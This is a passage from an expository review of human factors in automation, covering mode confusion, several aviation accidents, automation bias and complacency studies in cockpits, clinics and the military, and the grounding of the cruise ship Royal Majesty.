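The two already differ after the second event, but the difference is harmless because the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet in either state. They lead to different outcomes only after the pilot enters the new climb rate. The display did give a cue when the word showing that capture was armed disappeared. As with the lost guidance beam in Sarter and Woods's experiment, the pilot had to notice that something was missing.

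### Searching for surprises by computer

Engineers can look for such points before anyone flies the aircraft. In a method called model checking, an analyst describes the machine and the pilot's mental model as two sets of states, with rules for moving between them, and states what it means for them to agree. In the climb example the condition is

pilot expects the climb to stop = capture is armed OR the aircraft is leveling off.

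A program then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks the condition. Rushby used one called Murφ, which found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second.

Rushby also used Murφ to test a repair. Nancy Leveson and Palmer, who had found the same flaw by examining a specification by hand, had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Murφ showed that, in Rushby's version of the repaired design, a pilot who selected "altitude hold" during the climb would cancel the capture without expecting to. After Rushby fixed that, Murφ found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during leveling off would expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft would still level off. After another change, it found no disagreement in any of the seven states the system could reach.

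Model checking covers all possible sequences instead of the few covered in a simulator test, but it replaces real pilots with a very simple model of one. The analyst has to guess what the modeled pilot believes from manuals or experts, and the program cannot find a surprise that depends on a belief missing from the model. The program also checks only the description it is given, and Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88.

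The method does little to account for attention. Rushby added a forgetful pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, and showed that a light could prevent surprises if the pilot checked it before every action. The captain in Palmer's study would have had a tenth of a second to check it. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the method with simulations that represent events over time. This can help with timing, but it still requires assumptions about what a busy pilot will notice.

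### Three accidents

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), it is the accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally pressed the lever that selects go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew then engaged the autopilot in that mode while still trying to land. As the first officer pushed the control column to lower the nose, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer almost to its nose-up limit. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled.

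The mode appeared on the pilots' displays, and the captain noticed it and told the first officer to disengage it. In this most famous case of mode confusion, the crew therefore knew which mode was active, at least for part of the time, but did not know how to get out of it or what pushing against the autopilot would do. Japanese investigators found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or how to override the autopilot, and that no warning alerted them directly that the stabilizer was badly out of trim.

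Turkish Airlines flight 1951 fits the definition better. On February 25, 2009, the Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly showed minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle went into the mode it uses just before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle at nearly 2,000 feet. Idle thrust seemed normal to the pilots at first because they were above the normal approach path and needed low thrust to descend to it. Once the aircraft was on the path, they expected the throttle to hold their speed, but it stayed at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path until the stick shaker activated at about 460 feet, and nine people died in the crash that followed.

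The displays showed the throttle mode, "RETARD", and the falling airspeed. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew did not recognize the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated, and that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because it was not yet stable. It also found that the crew had no information about how a faulty left altimeter would affect the automatic throttle. As on the MAX nine years later, software working as designed acted on a single false reading from the left side of a 737.

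Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, killing three people. No sensor had failed. The plane was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode he expected to help him descend. Because the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, the autopilot started to climb instead. He disconnected it and pulled the throttles to idle, which put the automatic throttle into "HOLD", a mode that leaves the levers where they are. He believed the automatic throttle would still keep the speed from falling too low, but the speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target.

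The displays showed "HOLD" and the speed, but the crew responded to neither in time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It added that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described the complicated automation, which made a mode error more likely. A gap in knowledge underlay this mode confusion, since the pilot could have read "HOLD" correctly and still been wrong about what the automation would do.

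### Whether MCAS was a case of mode confusion

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied formal modeling to the MAX's trim system. Pulling the column back stopped a nose-down command from the autopilot but not one from MCAS, so a pilot who did not know which system had issued the command could not predict what pulling would do, though the engineers could. The pull corresponds to the input in the climb example after which the machine no longer matches the pilot's model of it.

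Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error, because the user cannot tell which mode the system is in. Their diagram is strong evidence that designers could have found the conflict on paper, although they drew it after the crashes, when everybody knew which part of the aircraft to model. The diagram alone would not have revealed the danger of a false angle-of-attack reading, because an analyst would have had to add that reading as a separate event.

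The term "mode confusion" fits the Lion Air crews badly. A pilot who confuses modes has a set of modes in mind and picks the wrong one. The Asiana pilot could at least have looked up the word on his display, but the Lion Air pilots' displays did not name MCAS and their manuals did not describe it, so even careful checking would not have led them to the right answer.

The two Lion Air crews experienced an automation surprise because they didn't know MCAS existed, which is a more basic problem than confusing modes they had learned. The captain of Lion Air 043 did pick a wrong function from those he knew when he blamed the speed trim system, and it was a good guess, since MCAS was an extension of that system. But he picked it because he didn't know about the right one. The difference affects the remedy. Better displays and more practice can help pilots who mix up modes they have learned, but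 adding the letters "MCAS" to a display would have done little for pilots who had never been told what they stood for.

Ethiopian 302 is harder to classify. Its crew had received warnings after the first crash and used the cutout switches quickly, so confusion about what was moving the stabilizer explains little of what followed. Their apparent decision to restore electric power near the end comes closest to mode confusion, if they expected to regain their trim switches without reactivating MCAS. They may equally have known the risk and taken it because the hand crank would not turn.

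## Automation bias

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A pharmacist makes an omission error if her computer shows no warning and she therefore hands over two drugs that interact dangerously, even though the leaflet in the box lists the interaction. She makes a commission error if she follows the computer's instruction to halve a dose, which is based on the wrong age for the patient, even though the prescription in her hand gives the right age.

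In both examples the pharmacist had other information that would have exposed the mistake, as the definition of automation bias requires. A person whose only instrument is wrong will probably make the wrong decision however carefully she thinks, so calling her biased would not explain her error.

### When following the machine is reasonable

An aid that is usually right deserves some trust, and someone who redid all its work would gain little from it. Suppose an aid sorts 1,000 X-rays into normal and abnormal and gets 900 right. A physician working alone gets 800 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She can always accept the aid's answer, always ignore it, or judge each X-ray before seeing the aid's answer and look again wherever her answer differs. The table assumes that this second look is right nine times out of ten.

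| Cases | Number | Right if she always defers | Right if she ignores the aid | Right if she checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and physician both right | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the aid right | 180 | 180 | 0 | 162 |
| Only the physician right | 80 | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 954 |

The physician makes 100 fewer errors by deferring to the aid than by working alone. Checking independently prevents another 54, but only because her second look is so accurate. She and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of them, or 69 percent. If her second look were right less often than the aid in those cases, she would do better to defer.

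Checking also takes her about 83 hours at five minutes an X-ray, not counting the second looks, or about an hour and a half for each of the 54 errors she prevents. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but not if they are spelling mistakes. She prevents fewer errors if the same X-rays are hard for both her and the aid, because both will then give the same wrong answer more often, or if she sees the aid's answer first and it influences her judgment.

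Agreement with a wrong machine is weak evidence of automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120. But in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

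The pathologists gave up 12 correct diagnoses and did not match the model in another 27 readings, so they can have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings. The 12 they gave up were therefore at least 31 percent of their correct diagnoses. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists do not always reach the same answer when they read a slide twice.

To show bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the aid and whether contrary evidence was available. It also helps to know whether the person follows bad advice as readily as good advice, and how much time or effort a check would have taken. Alberdi (2009) warned that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead. It can lead managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of these errors.

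### The founding experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study to the industry as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail.

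Eighty students performed a computer task that imitated the monitoring and tracking work of flying. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

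| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The report does not give the number of correct responses without the aid for the six wrong instructions, but it can be calculated by subtraction from the total. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it, and obeyed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them on the 88 events that it handled correctly. Anyone deciding whether to install such an aid would have to weigh how serious the 12 events it mishandled were compared with the other 88.

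Students with the aid did not track significantly better with the joystick than students without it, so any attention they saved by leaving the gauges to the aid, which announced 94 percent of events, had no visible benefit. Saving attention is an even weaker justification for following the aid's wrong instructions, because the students could have checked them by glancing at one gauge. Overestimating the aid does not explain the errors either, since on average the students guessed that it announced only 81 percent of events. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

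Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on computer screens. In one scenario, a false fire warning led pilots to shut down an engine, although its other indications were normal. This met the definition of a commission error but was not obviously a bad decision, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. The pilots' later accounts are more revealing, because they tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not appeared. They may have filled in these cues afterwards, so this does not prove that they thought they had checked.

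The experimenters told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When Mosier and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so an airline could not count on a rule making pilots accountable to have the same effect.

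A second person seems an obvious safeguard. Skitka's report describes a further experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

of the time, or about 0.6 events in six. The pairs in fact did no better than the students working alone. The second student had multiplication problems to solve as well, which kept him from being a full-time monitor, but a real copilot has other work too.

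Students who received training about omission and commission errors obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. None of these measures reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version of the crew study. A likely reason is that trained people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing.

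### Clinicians given wrong advice

Much of the evidence now comes from medicine, because hospitals are adopting AI and researchers can insert errors into its advice without harming patients. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

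Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that the radiologists never rated the images without suggestions. It is therefore unknown how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have misrated anyway.

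*Automation bias in action*, a British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, tracked the gaze of ten breast-screening readers, who judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent, and that when it wrongly marked a healthy case, the rate at which they correctly cleared such cases rose from 21 percent to 39 percent. The readers were prone to omission errors but resisted commission errors, whereas Skitka's students made many errors of both kinds. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 14 cases of each type of AI error and the unaided reading always came first.

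People may make omission errors because they don't look for other evidence, or because they see it and discount it when the machine reports nothing. In the gaze data, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47 on the cancers that the tool missed, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may well have looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

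Language models can explain their answers fluently, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six answers. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians given flawed answers scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged 28 points in each.

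NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that these physicians would have done better alone on the altered cases. It does show that trained physicians missed wrong answers. It is less clear that they trusted the model too much, because even a physician who gives advice exactly the weight it deserves will score lower when the advice is bad. The error rate of 30 or 50 percent was also far higher than the 2.3 percent in the lung pathology trial.

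*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up published in June 2026, randomized 72 physicians and found that an accuracy rating beside each ChatGPT-5.1 answer and a reminder of the model's general accuracy together raised scores by 7.6 points. This suggests that at least some of the errors were avoidable.

People may make the same errors when advice comes from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. If a colleague's mistake misleads a physician just as easily, "automation bias" is partly the ordinary risk of taking advice. Automation can still mislead more people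 than a colleague can, because one faulty program can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals.

### Good advice that people reject

People also reject automated advice that they would do better to follow, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic have found the effect, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A count of studies does not show how large the effect is. The claim about experts fits Dratsch's results, in which the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions least, though the same skepticism would put them at a disadvantage when a suggestion is right.

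Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. These physicians scored 76 percent and the others 74, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access therefore gained almost nothing from a model that diagnosed better than they did. Aversion to the model may explain this, and they may also have asked it narrower questions than the researchers did. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more favorable result, a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, although physicians using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

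An experiment can measure both failures in the same people. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The informative cases are those in which physician and system initially disagreed and one of them was right:

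| Initial answers | Cases | What the physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | 171 | Adopted the correct answer in 110 and failed to in 61 |
| Physician right, system wrong | 48 | Kept the correct answer in 31 and abandoned it in 17 |

When the physicians disagreed with the system, they rejected its good advice 36 percent of the time and followed its bad advice 35 percent of the time. The system was right more often than they were in these disagreements, so they missed 61 correct answers by ignoring good advice and 17 by following bad advice. If a hospital responded by warning its staff against automation bias, it might well lower their accuracy.

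Chanda and colleagues point out that if the physicians had deferred blindly, they would have adopted nearly all the good advice and kept hardly any of their own correct answers, which they did not do. The exception was when a source seemed to support bad advice. Physicians then abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed supportive. It is debatable whether this is automation bias as Mosier and Skitka define it. The physicians did seek and weigh further information, but the system had chosen that information. They also judged the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

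Results vary as much elsewhere. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and relied on its correct advice more than on its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

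Most of this evidence comes from written or archived cases, where errors cannot harm patients. One trial in clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's report from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could miss occasional deference.

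### Military decisions and the Patriot shootdowns

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in a partly or wholly obscured picture as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

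Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. The estimated chance of switching after an AI recommendation was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people with slight knowledge and better judgment among the well informed.

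The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows who took advice but not whether they relied on it too much. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. People who are close to guessing should usually accept the opinion of a well-tested aid.

Soldiers may respond differently from the public. In *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. They were averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but less so when the recommendations were explained. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the study about Lavender, an AI system used in the war in Gaza, whose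 operators reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Soldiers in an experiment have no backlog of targets and know that researchers are watching, so they may be more cautious than they would be at work.

The most cited military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defense missiles shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the radio system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not work. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

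The crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that the computer was wrong, although firing on a false classification resembles a typical commission error. The computer had labeled the aircraft as a missile coming toward them, their electronic query brought no friendly reply, and according to the British inquiry they had about a minute to decide. If the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. There is a stronger case that the organization that deployed them was biased, since its commanders had months to consider how often the software might mistake an aircraft for a missile.

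### Whether the 737 MAX crews showed automation bias

The MAX pilots largely resisted MCAS rather than deferring to it. The captain of Lion Air 610 trimmed against it after each of the 21 commands it issued in five minutes, and the Ethiopian crew cut off the stabilizer motor within about 38 seconds. MCAS also moved the stabilizer directly, rather than offering advice that a pilot could accept or reject.

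The aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack vanes, so a pilot might have failed to suspect the left vane because no alert appeared. This would be an omission error only if he had neglected to check another source, and neither crew had a cockpit display of the two readings.

The Ethiopian captain's use of the autopilot comes closer to automation bias. He kept trying to engage it while the stick shaker was active and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds, so he was trying to hand control to a computer despite signs that something was wrong with its data. But he may have missed some of those signs or wanted to reduce his workload, and nothing on record shows that he took the autopilot's behavior as proof that the aircraft was working properly.

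The same crew left the thrust to the automatic throttle although the aircraft was flying too fast. This also resembles an omission error, except that the aircraft did give an overspeed warning. The error on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 fits the definition better, because the crew relied on the automatic throttle while their displays showed the airspeed falling.

Some writers, including Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), define automation bias broadly enough to cover whole organizations. That paper's case studies include incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Under a broad definition, one could say that Boeing relied too much on a function driven by a single sensor.

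The narrower definition does not fit Boeing's engineers, because they did not accept a computer's output in place of their own inquiry. The closest case is the engineer who told a colleague that MCAS would shut down if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, but he was mistaken about a design he could have looked up. The safety assessment went wrong mainly because it assumed too much of pilots. The training that reduced commission errors among Skitka's students would have given Boeing's engineers no reason to question that assumption.

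## Complacency and the limits of monitoring

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, so infrequent checking alone does not prove it. A night guard who reads a boiler gauge once an hour may be checking too rarely, often enough or too often, depending on how often the boiler fails, how fast a failure does damage and what else he has to guard.

Missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent, although some researchers have treated it as proof. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots in a flight simulation, defined complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under that definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent, even someone who was dealing with a more urgent problem.

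Complacency also differs from losing vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals during a long watch. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. With nothing else to look at, they were checking constantly but still missed jumps.

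### The experiment that established the effect

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at monitoring. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Most of them had to steer and manage the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

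For some participants, the routine consistently caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were doing much worse. On average, they detected 33 percent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82 percent for the other group.

In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. The gauges were therefore readable, and watching them for half an hour did not by itself tire people out. The problem appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time, so researchers now treat complacency mainly as a matter of how people divide their attention.

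The constant condition included people whose automated routine missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, so an excellent record cannot fully explain complacency. Perhaps people have no reason to reconsider how they divide their time when the record is steady, even if it is poor. The failures were also far more frequent than any pilot would encounter. Even the better routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a pilot may go through a career without seeing a particular system fail.

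### How often a person should check

Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this kind of inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person can look at only one thing at a time, so even the best schedule of checks leaves gaps, and a failure may occur during one of them. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best schedule and show that the person checked less often than it requires.

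Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours, and each check takes five seconds that the person could have spent on other tasks. The damage grows steadily until he notices the failure, and every hour of delay costs as much as losing 1,000 hours of his attention. If he checks every *T* hours, he will discover a failure *T*/2 hours late on average. The total cost per hour of operation is then

*c*/*T* + *λDT*/2,

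where *c* is the time a check takes (1/720 of an hour), *λ* is the failure rate (1/10,000 per hour) and *D* is the cost of an hour's delay (1,000). The cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/*λD*) = 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes.

| Time between checks | Seconds per hour spent checking | Expected damage per hour, in seconds of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 3 | 303 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
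| 30 minutes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 180 | 185 |

The best interval for checking this system is ten minutes, so someone who checks it every 30 minutes is complacent and someone who checks it every minute is wasting effort. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If the system failed 100 times as often, the person should check it ten times as often, or once a minute.

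In a vehicle, people often have limited time to respond to a failure. If a crash follows unless somebody acts within a minute, a person who checks every ten minutes will catch only one failure in ten soon enough to prevent a crash. When a crash would be serious enough, that person should check every minute, however rarely the system fails. At five seconds per check, twelve such systems would take the whole minute and leave no time for flying or driving. With a thirteenth, even a perfectly conscientious person will miss some failures.

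In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson applied similar reasoning to published data from a multiple-task flight simulation. They calculated that the best checking strategy was the same at every level of reliability, much as in the deadline case. People whose automation had constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

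Other researchers met Moray and Inagaki's challenge by recording what people checked. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. They compared the readings each person consulted with those needed to verify the diagnosis. Participants consulted too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Records of what people checked are better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, although complete verification is a strict standard for someone with other work to do.

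### A shared explanation for complacency and automation bias

In the pharmacy example of automation bias, the computer gives no warning and the pharmacist does not read the leaflet. This could equally be called complacency, because she failed to check the computer. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, attribute failures after wrong advice to automation bias and failures after missing advice to complacency, so an omission error like hers would count as complacency.

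Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two are overlapping effects of attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the raw information behind an automated system and more to their other work. They then notice an unannounced failure late or not at all, and follow wrong advice without weighing the evidence against it. Sometimes they look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in, so a record of where they looked would not reveal the problem.

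The model also includes a feedback loop. Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the automation is usually right, and it immediately rewards the person by saving time, so they learn to skip more checks. On this account, complacency develops through ordinary learning and doesn't require laziness or carelessness.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did reduce commission errors among Skitka's students, so the conclusion about training is reasonable if it means that an organization should not count on training to eliminate the errors, but not if it means that training has no effect.

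### The charge that complacency is only a label

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized their field for explaining accidents with folk models, by which they meant everyday ideas that sound like scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency.

Dekker and Hollnagel raised three objections to explanations such as complacency. The first is that they replace one label with another. If investigators blame complacency for a driver's failure to look at the road, and their only evidence of complacency is that he did not look, they have described his behavior twice. The second is that nobody can prove such an explanation wrong, because a driver is judged complacent if he misses a hazard and not complacent if he catches it. The third is that people stretch the concept to situations it was never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers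 to rely less on uncertain states of mind and to study characteristics of performance instead.

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiological signals and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. A pilot may have a high workload and still fly well, for example. Claims about workload can therefore be tested and shown to be false. They also accused their critics of factual and conceptual errors. But complacency, the critique's main example, was not among the three concepts they defended.

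Parasuraman and Manzey later defended the concept of complacency more fully in their review. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker argued that a model linking complacency, attention and lost awareness was still circular.

The charge of circularity is valid for any account that infers complacency from the accident itself, but not for Bahner's experiment, where the researchers measured checking separately from errors and could have found that people checked enough. Even there, "complacency" is only a label for checking too little. An explanation has to identify the causes, such as competing tasks, automation that has worked reliably, or a display that makes checking slow.

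Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broaden their earlier criticism in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, objecting to the treatment of people's variability as a defect, because systems work largely thanks to people who adapt when designs fall short. A theory of complacency draws its evidence from cases where monitoring failed, so it can easily miss the many cases where somebody noticed a problem and dealt with it.

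### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody died. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. According to Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), the receiver lost the satellite signal shortly after departure because its antenna had separated from the cable. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and does not correct for drift from wind and current. The autopilot followed this estimate for more than a day.

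The officers did check their position. They plotted it on a chart every hour, and the captain repeatedly came to the bridge to look at the chart and at a map overlaid on the radar. But the hourly positions came from the same GPS receiver the autopilot used, and the radar map matched them, so plotting every ten minutes would not have revealed the error.

The useful check was to compare the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system whose receiver was also on the bridge. Doing this for a minute every hour would have taken about half an hour over the whole crossing. The second officer, who had the last watch, said it was not his practice to compare them. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the grounding, because if the error grew steadily from departure, it was already about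 14 miles by then.

By the sampling argument, not using Loran-C was complacent, since the check took little effort and a grounding could have killed people. But complacency does not describe everything the officers did. The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the captain asked about the next buoy, the second officer said he had seen it, although he had not. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on course. His errors are closer to automation bias, because he had contrary evidence but relied on the GPS.

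The ship also had a shallow-water alarm that did not depend on anyone's attention. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the crew had kept it at zero meters after leaving Bermuda instead of resetting it to three. At three meters, it would have sounded over shoals the ship crossed before grounding.

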